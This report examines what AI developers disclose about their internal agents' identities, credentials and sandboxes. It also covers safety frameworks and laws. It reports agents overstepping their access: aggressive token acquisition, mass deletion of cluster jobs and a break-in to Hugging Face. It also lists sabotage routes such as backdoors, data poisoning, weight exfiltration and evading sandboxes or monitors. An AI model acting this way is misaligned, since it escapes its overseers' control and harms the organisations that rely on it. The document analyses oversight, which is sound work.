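# What Frontier AI Developers Disclose About the Permissions of Their Internal AI Agents

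## What does it mean for an AI agent to have its own permissions?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also use them in-house as agents that write code, run experiments and operate internal systems. Some have published what some of their agents are allowed to access, but none has done so for all of its agents.

An internal agent is an AI model that a developer runs inside its own organisation with tools that let it act, such as a command line, a code repository or a chat account. Its permissions are the systems and data that its identity may access and the actions that identity may take. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence about what such systems could reach, so it could list only what they might conceivably reach. The list included computing clusters, internal databases, the company's own code and even the model weights,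 which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explained that outsiders see little of how companies use AI internally because this use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that follow a public release. Outsiders therefore depend on what the company decides to publish. Yet internal systems can get access that no customer's chatbot has, including write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs.

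Developers have published more since then, and the agents have taken on more of the work. By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic, according to Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026).

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what the request involves. An engineer who logs in with a password and a security key has authenticated, but she still needs authorisation to open the payroll database. Software authenticates with a credential, usually a secret key or a token (a short piece of signed data), and in many designs whoever holds the token can use it.

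Agents complicate both authentication and authorization. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that when an agent works on a person's behalf, the system must authenticate both the agent's software and the person. It must also capture the person's intention to give the agent particular permissions.

The usual security rule for authorisation is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. Someone must therefore know in advance what the task needs. That is harder for an agent, which picks its steps as it goes, than for a payroll program, which does much the same thing every month. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists as an open question how to set least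 privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

### Borrowed credentials, delegated identities and service accounts

An agent with borrowed credentials acts through an employee's login and so can use that employee's permissions. This happens when an engineer starts a coding agent in a terminal where she has already logged in to everything. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one access token for another, calls the formal counterpart "impersonation." A program that impersonates a person has that person's rights within some defined context, and a system that receives the program's token cannot tell the program from the person.

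The audit log, a system's record of who did what, then contains the engineer's name whether she typed the command or the agent issued it. South describes this as common today. The developer may keep a separate record of the agent's session, and an investigator could try to match the two records by time, but the database's own log will not show which of them issued the command.

An agent with a delegated identity acts on authority from a named person, which is marked as delegated and may be narrower than the person's own. Jones and colleagues define a procedure in which the requesting software sends an authorisation server a token representing the person and, for delegation, typically a second token representing the agent. The request can also specify the service and the scope of access. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token, which can name the person as subject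 and the agent as actor. The new token can be short-lived; one in the standard's examples expires after a minute.

A log that keeps both names shows who authorised an action and which agent carried it out, but logs may not keep both. The standard lets the server's operator decide whether to issue tokens that contain both names. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal for a further standard, notes that existing specifications provide no consistent way to represent the actor across several common kinds of token.

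Marking a token as the agent's is separate from narrowing what it permits. An impersonation token can be tightly limited in scope or duration and still name only the employee, and a token that names the agent can carry all of the employee's permissions.

A service account is an identity that belongs to a piece of software, with its own permissions and no tie to an employee's login. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that places the company's Claude model in Slack, uses service accounts in shared channels. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity* documentation, a code change that the agent proposes there appears under the name of the Claude GitHub App. This record distinguishes the software's work from an employee's, but by itself it may not show who asked for the work or which copy of the agent did it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of instances can run at once under one agent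 identity, each with the same credential.

An agent with its own identity can still have too many permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists familiar faults of service accounts: long-lived credentials that developers embed in configuration files, and standing (always active) access that nobody reviews. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical case. A procurement agent has its own identity and broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts, and the company checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's identity,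 which delays detection. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

Specialists disagree about the best arrangement. South wants delegation to replace impersonation because the agent then stays identifiable. Clinton, whose company runs its own agents on either service accounts or human credentials, thinks delegation makes accountability ambiguous because the agent enters systems that the person is not watching. Both can be right, since a token that names both the person and the agent records who granted the authority but doesn't settle who is accountable for what the agent then did.

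### What a sandbox changes

A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and commands a running agent can use, even if its identity permits more. Claude Tag is designed to keep the sandbox separate from the agent's identity. Anthropic's *Security and data* says that each Slack thread runs in its own sandbox, which holds no credentials, and that outgoing requests pass through a proxy that adds the agent's credential.

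Set notation makes the difference exact. Let U be the systems the employee may reach, G the systems a service account may reach, and S the systems the sandbox allows. The symbol ∩ stands for the systems two sets have in common.

- With borrowed credentials, the agent reaches U ∩ S.
- With a service account, the agent reaches G ∩ S.

If the sandbox fails, S no longer limits the agent, which can then reach all of U or all of G. A delegated identity works the same way. If D is the delegated grant, which is some or all of U, the agent can reach D ∩ S while the sandbox works and all of D if it fails.

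Suppose an engineer can open 40 systems, and a sandbox allows 5 of them. The service account has access to 3 of those 5. The engineer can delegate access to 10 of her 40 systems, including the 5 that the sandbox allows.

| Arrangement | Systems in reach while the sandbox holds | Systems in reach if it fails | Name in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed credentials | 5 | 40 | The engineer |
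| Delegated identity | 5 | 10 | Engineer and agent, if the system records both |
| Service account | 3 | 3 | The service account |

On an ordinary day the arrangements look much alike, 5 systems against 3. After a sandbox failure the gap is 40 against 3.

"Our agents are sandboxed" is a claim about S, while "our agents have narrower permissions than staff" compares G or D with U. A company could truthfully say its agents are sandboxed even if every one of them ran on an engineer's full login, and it could truthfully say they have narrower permissions than staff even if they ran on a service account with no sandbox. For example, the sandbox settings of OpenAI's coding agent Codex are information about S, and a reader cannot work out U or G from them.

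The model is crude in several ways, and some of them matter for reading what developers publish.

The agent's permissions, G, need not all be among the user's, U. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that a channel member who has no direct access to a code repository can still ask the agent to read it, provided the channel's profile grants that access. Suppose our engineer cannot open one of the 3 systems that the service account and the sandbox both allow. The agent has far fewer permissions than she has, but she can use it to reach a system she could not open herself. Calling an agent's permissions "narrower" because there are fewer of them is therefore a weaker claim than saying they are a subset of the user's. Anthropic plans an optional check that would require both the channel's permissions and the requesting person's, which in this notation is U ∩ G ∩ S and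 would leave the agent in the example with 2 systems.

Counting systems also hides what the agent may do in each. Reading a log and deleting it are different permissions, so the members of these sets should really be pairs of a system and an action. The pairs can multiply without anybody intending it. Under the token standard, a request that names several services and several scopes is in effect a request for every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read logs and write documents, and asks for both in a single token, has also asked to write to the logs. (The server can refuse, or grant less.)

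Another assumption is that an agent outside its sandbox still has its credential. In some systems, such as Claude Tag, a proxy holds the credential instead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this arrangement credential separation. An agent that breaks out of such a system may reach less than G. An escaped agent might also find someone else's credentials and reach more than G. U and G describe only what the agent can do with the identity it was meant to have.

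Finally, agents can ask each other to do things. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helps with security incidents. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, before any human was present, the agent messaged a second internal agent that could write code and requested a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went to production. The first agent could now get code written, even though its G had not changed.

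### Six disclosure questions

No finished official checklist exists for agent permissions. NIST took comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues from February to April 2026, and NCCoE still invites them on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The distinctions above lead to six questions that a developer could answer about any internal agent.

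1. **Whose identity does the agent use?** The answer may be an employee's, a delegated one or the agent's own. Some designs go further and create a new identity for each task, an option that *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) sets beside identities for users and for agents.
2. **How much narrower are its permissions than the employee's?** A full answer would include whether they are a subset of the employee's or merely fewer.
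3. **Which systems are closed to it?** For an AI developer the obvious candidates are the model weights, training runs, production keys and the logs that record the agent's own behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating agents where they have no write access to logs.
4. **How long do its credentials last?** They might stay valid for months or expire with the task. The same agencies want just-in-time credentials, issued at the moment of need, for privileged or high-impact actions.
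5. **Who can widen its access?** It could be an administrator, the employee at the keyboard or the agent itself. The agencies would forbid agents to modify their own privileges, and would leave it to the system's designers or operators to decide when a human must approve an action.
6. **Do the logs tell agent from person?** Without that, an outside investigator may be unable to check the answers to the other five after an incident.

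Published answers come in three grades. A specific statement names an agent, or a definite class of agents, and gives an answer that someone with access could check. For example, Clinton writes that the incident-response agent can read production logs, post in Slack and draft new documents, but cannot edit, delete or change permissions. A general statement gives a rule or an aim without identifying the agents and systems it covers, or its exceptions. The same post also gives the general principle that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing.

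Statements about products should be treated separately from statements about internal agents. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag describes how the product works and what customers can configure. Clinton writes that Anthropic runs an internal version of a similar system. This makes it likely that the designs are similar, but customer documentation cannot establish which permissions Anthropic gave its internal version.

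The third grade is silence. Clinton's post does not give the lifetime of the incident-response agent's credentials, and although it mentions a review process for new uses of agents, it does not identify who could give this one a fourth tool. Anthropic may well have strict rules on both points, so silence is not evidence that a control is missing. Because one post can contain all three grades, the grades apply to each answer about each agent rather than to a company as a whole.

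## What do safety frameworks, security standards and laws require developers to say?

None of the main AI laws or security standards requires a developer to publish what its internal agents can access. These laws and standards require an account of how the developer manages severe risks or runs its security, which may or may not cover agents' permissions. A more detailed account often goes to a regulator, an auditor or the developer's own staff.

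Most of the wording on agents is in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities developers look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes, so whether a regulator can enforce a promise depends on which document it appears in.

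### Anthropic's policy and roadmap

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Its main table lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The wording closest to agent permissions is in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

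The relevant row covers misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this situation to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. A developer in that position should make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. As the risk grows, the argument would probably combine capability tests, monitoring, evidence about how the model tends to behave, and "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review."

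Compartmentalisation and restriction limit what an agent can reach, so they are relevant to the second and third disclosure questions (how much narrower the agent's permissions are than an employee's, and which systems it cannot access). But a developer could base most of its argument on the other kinds of evidence. For this row, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The policy does not cover the identities or credentials that agents use.

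Anthropic could disclose more in the risk reports that the policy requires it to publish every three to six months. Each report must document the mitigations in place, including any limits on agents' access that serve as mitigations, and discuss how well they work. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including at least any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once a report has described a mitigation, Anthropic must keep to it or report noteworthy changes. For instance, if Anthropic reported that no agent could alter training logs and later gave one that ability, it would need to correct the statement in a later report, provided it judged the change noteworthy.

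Anthropic may redact the public version of the report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to meet legal obligations. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a minimally redacted version. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that meets the policy's capability threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewer sees nearly everything and comments publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. The public could therefore learn that Anthropic withheld something important about agents' access without learning what that access was.

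Earlier editions of the policy listed required controls for each safety level. Anthropic has dropped that approach for future levels of capability as too rigid, and now prefers to set out what a developer must argue and which threats the developer must address. This is defensible, since a list of controls written in 2024 could easily miss the ways people use agents in 2026. But outside readers will find a general argument for safety much harder to check than a specific control, which they can compare with an incident or an audit.

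Anthropic (2026) keeps a set of security plans from October 2024 on the policy's web page. They include a separate set of permissions for each employee role. For model weights, Anthropic planned to replace persistent high-privilege access with temporary access limited to the necessary permissions. To get this access, an employee would need a prompt from a hardware authentication device, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and they do not mention agents. Such rules would apply to an agent using an employee's credentials, but an agent with its own service account would need separate rules.

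Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic (2026) aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI." This bears on the sixth disclosure question, whether logs distinguish agents' actions from people's. A search for misconduct by AI insiders would work poorly if the records attributed every agent's action to an employee, so the goal implies some way of telling them apart, which the roadmap doesn't describe.

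In an October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces, not access credentials). The signing came out of a project to verify that outputs come from a particular set of model weights. The signatures could help show that a given model wrote a command, but investigators would still need other records to identify which agent issued it and under whose login.

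### OpenAI's two frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) applies to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including "significant agents deployed only internally." An existing model can also come back under review if OpenAI changes its deployment so significantly that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Giving an old agent much wider access could plausibly count, although OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding major new features.

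OpenAI's framework lists five claims that the company might make about why a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act harmfully because system design and "restricted permissions" leave it no means to do so. The others are that the model lacks the capability, has good values, follows instructions reliably, or works under effective oversight. OpenAI presents all five as potential claims, and its more detailed examples as illustrations, not as a checklist for any given launch. OpenAI therefore recognises restricted permissions as a safeguard but does not commit to them for any particular agent.

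In OpenAI's main table of the capabilities it tracks most closely, only the cybersecurity row requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could damage OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, praised the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but found the framework weak as a commitment because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The same criticism applies to permissions, since an agent described as "restricted" could have access to 3 systems or 300.

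OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report on safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards when it makes a major deployment of a model beyond the "High" capability threshold, but it may summarise or redact that information to protect safety or intellectual property.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. The company had started to require stronger sandboxes for workloads that run untrusted code, and had reconfigured its research environment to, among other things, "reduce standing privileges." This relates to the fourth disclosure question, how long credentials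 last, but the post describes the change only in general terms. It does not specify which identities lost privileges, how many privileges they kept, or whether the identities belonged to people, agents or other software.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. Under the framework, a Critical model needs additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

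OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes in more detail how the protections differ by stage. In research, sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines isolate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the cluster off from the internet. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may gain broader access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In the notation used earlier, the research measures mostly describe S, the systems that the sandbox allows. U and G matter most when agents do employees' work, but the post's description of that stage is too general to show whether an agent uses the employee's permissions or its own.

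On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under Californian law and the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally." For internally deployed models, it addresses the risk that a model gets around oversight.

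Its section on insider threats is mainly about people. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and looks for anomalous activity. The section also says that OpenAI sandboxes model execution and restricts outgoing connections by default. For unreleased model weights, the document lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one party, detailed logging and a rule limiting interface access to authorised personnel. It does not explain how the access rule applies to an agent running under an authorised person's login. The document does not mention agents' identities or credentials.

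### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and the company had already planned to review one before releasing models that reached certain capability levels. Reviewers could examine an agent's permissions closely without any of the detail becoming public.

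*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of developers including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The shared elements it identifies include capability thresholds, protection of model weights from unauthorised actors, measures against misuse of deployed models, and conditions for halting deployment. An AI agent could count as an unauthorised actor, though the usual worry is theft by humans.

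The individual frameworks have the same emphasis. Meta's, from February 2025, would limit access to a model with critical risk to a small number of experts. xAI's, from August 2025, aimed for security good enough to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor. Microsoft's and Amazon's, both from February 2025, treat advanced autonomy or the automation of AI research as a capability to watch for. Rules like Meta's and xAI's control who can access the model, which is separate from the permissions the model has when it runs as an agent. A company could keep nearly everyone from accessing its weights and still let the running model read most of its internal documents.

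### Security levels, certificates and audit reports

RAND, a US research organisation, published a voluntary scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs. Level 4 should hold against the standard operations of leading state-backed attackers, and level 5 against their top-priority ones. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with" level 4 at its higher capability thresholds, but this is not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level. Even a verified level 4 would be evidence only about the security of the weights, which are one of the systems an agent might reach.

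ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. To get certified, a company hires an independent auditor to check that it has a system, within a stated scope, for identifying security risks and choosing controls. The companion guidance, ISO 27002, covers the identities of software as well as people, and recommends separate approval and continuing oversight for the non-human ones. An auditor could therefore ask an AI developer how it creates and reviews its agents' accounts. The certificate would show that the company passed and what the audit covered, but it would not include the developer's answers.

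In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm describes a company's systems, tests its controls and lists the failures it found. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report covers how they worked over a period of months. Companies usually show these reports to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a bank that buys an AI developer's services may know more about the developer's access controls than the public does. But each report covers only the systems in scope, and a report on a customer product need not cover the developer's internal research tools.

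ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI that covers policies, responsibilities and impact assessments. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for governing AI, but outsiders cannot use it to determine what a particular agent is allowed to do.

Certifications and audits involve an outsider's judgement, but a developer can describe its own practices as "aligned with" or "informed by" a standard without one. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among its security measures. It also describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards, and its approach to risk as "informed by" several standards, including ISO 42001. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certification in January 2025, whereas its October 2024 security plans referred to an approach "aligned with" ISO 27001.

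NIST's concept paper on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, comes closest to addressing the six disclosure questions because it covers how an organisation should identify agents, authorise them and log their actions. It only proposes a project, so no developer can yet claim to comply with it, and any resulting guidance would be voluntary for private companies. "Agent" also covers very different products, so a standard that suits a coding assistant on one engineer's laptop may be a poor fit for an agent that dozens of people share in a chat channel. In a response to a consultation on agent security, Anthropic pointed out that agents differ in their architecture, in their relationship to the user and in which security controls make sense.

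### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The two differ a good deal in who can read which disclosures.

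| Document | Who receives the full version | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: safety framework | The developer keeps it | The framework, with any redactions |
| California: summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, because they are exempt from public records requests |
| California: reports of critical safety incidents | The same office | Anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly report, starting in 2027 |
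| EU Code: model report | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. This is the clearest legal basis in the United States for disclosure about internal agents, but a developer could comply without naming any agent or system. OpenAI defines its framework's internal scope more narrowly than the law does, mentioning only circumvention of oversight, which the law gives as one example. The difference may just be loose drafting.

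The threshold for catastrophe also excludes most questions about permissions from these requirements. OpenAI follows the law in counting a risk as catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that can read every employee's salary is a serious security problem, but it falls well below that threshold. Write access to the systems that monitor other agents is more likely to meet it, because such access could help a model evade control.

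Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, described these disclosures as confidential and argued that the bill would formalise practices already followed by Anthropic and many other developers. The summaries could include details of agents' permissions, and confidentiality removes one reason to leave them out. But the law does not specifically require those details, and a summary may be short.

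The public transparency reports that SB 53 requires are less useful for learning about internal agents. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company does not trigger the requirement, however much access it has.

The law may have its greatest effect on statements that developers choose to make. A large developer must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI's sentence about sandboxed execution is in its legal framework, so these rules apply to it. Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic says covers risks including AI sabotage and loss of control. Its *Responsible Scaling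 Policy* is a separate document, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the legal frameworks. These rules give companies a reason to describe agents' access accurately, but they may also encourage vague descriptions.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report could reveal an agent's permissions if they contributed to the incident, but it would go to the state, and only after the harm or near miss. As in California, developers will decide how much detail about access to include in their frameworks.

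The EU Code is more detailed. It treats models themselves as possible insider threats that could copy out their own weights or commit sabotage, and the protections it asks for include sandboxes around models. The security table in OpenAI's framework follows the Code's headings closely, which probably explains why it lists sandboxed models beside employee screening. The Code also requires the model report to describe how the developer uses the model, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It would be hard to describe this well without some account of the agent's access. The AI Office would receive the description, and if it lacked detail, the Commission could request more using its powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against model providers since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI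 signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The EU rules apply less clearly to a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market. An explanatory passage exempts models used for purely internal processes under some conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how current rules handle internal deployment, including this kind of ambiguity about scope and the difference between what companies and regulators know.

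Their remaining objection is about timing, and it applies especially to permissions. Regulators receive assessments made at a particular moment, while internal systems change continuously. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. But an administrator can widen an agent's access in an afternoon without changing the model. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will also update a report if the way it uses a model, or integrates it into its own systems, materially increases the risk and so undermines the case for accepting that risk. That would cover a dangerous expansion of access, but only if someone at OpenAI recognised the danger.

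## What do system cards and risk reports say internal agents can reach?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that limits on access alone could not rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it had analysed for its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model already had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved.

The statement comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), part of a series of risk reports that began in October 2025. System cards, which developers publish with new models, mostly describe how a model performs and behaves in tests. Risk reports also cover safeguards and internal-only models, so they are the better place to look for statements about access.

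### Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

On October 26, 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed its pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible for Claude Opus 4, for four reasons: the model had limited abilities, it lacked consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models that Anthropic knew well, and the company had "incomplete but nontrivial monitoring and security measures that limit its affordances." Affordances are what a model can do with its tools and access. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any of the four could substantially raise the risk.

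Limited access was therefore an explicit part of the argument, but access was limited partly because the model was weak. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic noted that this unreliability greatly limited how widely it used the model and what affordances it gave it. Because this limit came from the model's unreliability rather than a security control, it would last only until someone trained a better model.

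Anthropic also took less reassurance from the model's weaknesses when considering one-off harmful actions than when considering long, careful plots. Permissions matter a great deal for one-off actions because an agent can delete a database it already has access to without an elaborate plan. Anthropic found it hardest to rule out harm from a model deliberately leaking the company's proprietary information. This implies that some agents could read information worth leaking, but doesn't show which information or how much.

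By February 2026 Anthropic was relying on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model describes its use across research and development, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, "in settings both with and without human operators." A reader can't tell from these areas of work which systems the model can reach. An agent that helps with model training might be able to launch a training run, or it might only read the logs.

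Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 was mostly that the model had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently, and that it was poor at hidden reasoning and at complex long-term plans. With security and monitoring in place, those weaknesses would make ambitious harm very difficult, so the security measures had to stop only a fairly unskilled saboteur.

The same report warned of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage," as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. An agent that collects tokens may gain more access than its own identity provides. The quoted line does not establish whose tokens they were or whether they gave access to anything new.

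Anthropic's first company-wide report, the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), repeated the description of Opus 4.6's uses and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. The threat it analysed included harm from models' "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations." Permissions matter here because an agent with delete rights can do the same damage by accident as on purpose.

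By April, Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the threat. The update on Mythos Preview excludes honest mistakes but still counts accidental side effects of misaligned actions. The formal argument therefore does not cover an agent that misreads an instruction and wipes the wrong directory, however wide its access.

### Mythos Preview and the permission it lacks

Anthropic's most direct statement about permissions is in the April update. Anthropic wrote that it used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that use computing resources, but that the model "does not have permission to manage access controls." This partly answers the fifth disclosure question, who can widen an agent's access. An agent running on Mythos Preview was not supposed to be able to do so.

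By default, an agent using an administrator's credentials could change other people's access. For Anthropic's statement to be true, the company must either keep agents out of administrators' sessions or remove that permission in some other way, but the clause doesn't specify which. It also doesn't cover indirect routes. Many companies keep their access rules in code, and if Anthropic does too, an agent could propose a change to the rules for a person to approve.

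The six routes to harm imply much about what else the agent can access. Two involve deliberately doing safety research badly, either slightly but constantly or in a few well-chosen places. The others are planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, copying the model's weights out of the company, and setting up an unauthorised copy that keeps running inside the company. A backdoor requires a way to change code, poisoning requires influence over data or the programs that produce it, and an unauthorised copy requires computing power. In its discussion of the model's opportunities, Anthropic did not specify which of these actions the model could not take.

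Anthropic discusses how one copy of the model might pass a harmful idea to others. Its examples of channels available to the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, include editing and pushing code and sending internal messages. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, so pushing code doesn't by itself put it into use. Where appropriate, Anthropic also tests whether new infrastructure code breaks security rules, for instance by letting two machines exchange traffic when they shouldn't.

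The review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. In effect, an agent could propose changes to development and infrastructure code, but may have been able to change some research code without review. This gap is a concern because much safety research runs on research code.

Anthropic trains and runs models on computing clusters, which are large groups of machines. The sandboxes it uses for training and evaluation are "not supposed to be granted generic cluster access", but it acknowledged that staff sometimes misconfigure them in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could exploit. The model did have some cluster access in everyday internal work, because the update mentions two occasions on which it inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. It must have been using an identity that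 could delete them.

For the most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic applied either some form of sandbox or a blocking classifier, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and can stop them. Some highly autonomous agents may therefore have had no sandbox. Anthropic had not tested the sandboxes or classifiers against the six routes to harm, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two.

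At the end of its discussion of weight security, Anthropic acknowledged that it sometimes gives Mythos Preview fairly sensitive access inside the company, and that this makes a leak of sensitive data more likely. Anthropic redacted text at this point, citing intellectual property in a footnote. So the public knows that exceptions existed, but not which systems they covered, how long they lasted or who approved them.

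Anthropic graded the factors that reduced each risk from Mythos Preview, and the grades are a fair indication of how much its argument relied on limited access. For the risk of the model copying out its own weights, Anthropic graded weight security, other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together as a weak factor. It gave moderate grades to both the model's probable lack of inclination and the limited stakes if the model did escape. For the risk of backdoors in code, it graded "other security infrastructure" as moderate. Overall, Anthropic's case relied more on the model being unlikely to attempt these actions than on it being unable to carry them out.

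This was consistent with Anthropic's broader policy. A month later, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described access sufficient to take down an internal service as "routine", and said the company would have rejected such access out of hand a year earlier.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. It raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher rating is not evidence that it had just widened its agents' access.

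The case in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the next three are that various kinds of misalignment are unlikely or would do little harm. Two more are that the company would probably, or at least somewhat probably, mitigate catastrophic harm. The last two concern whether the list of threats is adequate and whether anyone has deliberately corrupted a model. None of the eight is that the models lack the access to do serious damage, although limits on access could support the two claims about mitigation.

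One practice described in the report does tie access to risk. Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its released models and that it did not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic first deployed Model 2 on a limited basis, in places with better controls. The review before this deployment was much shorter than a review before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders.

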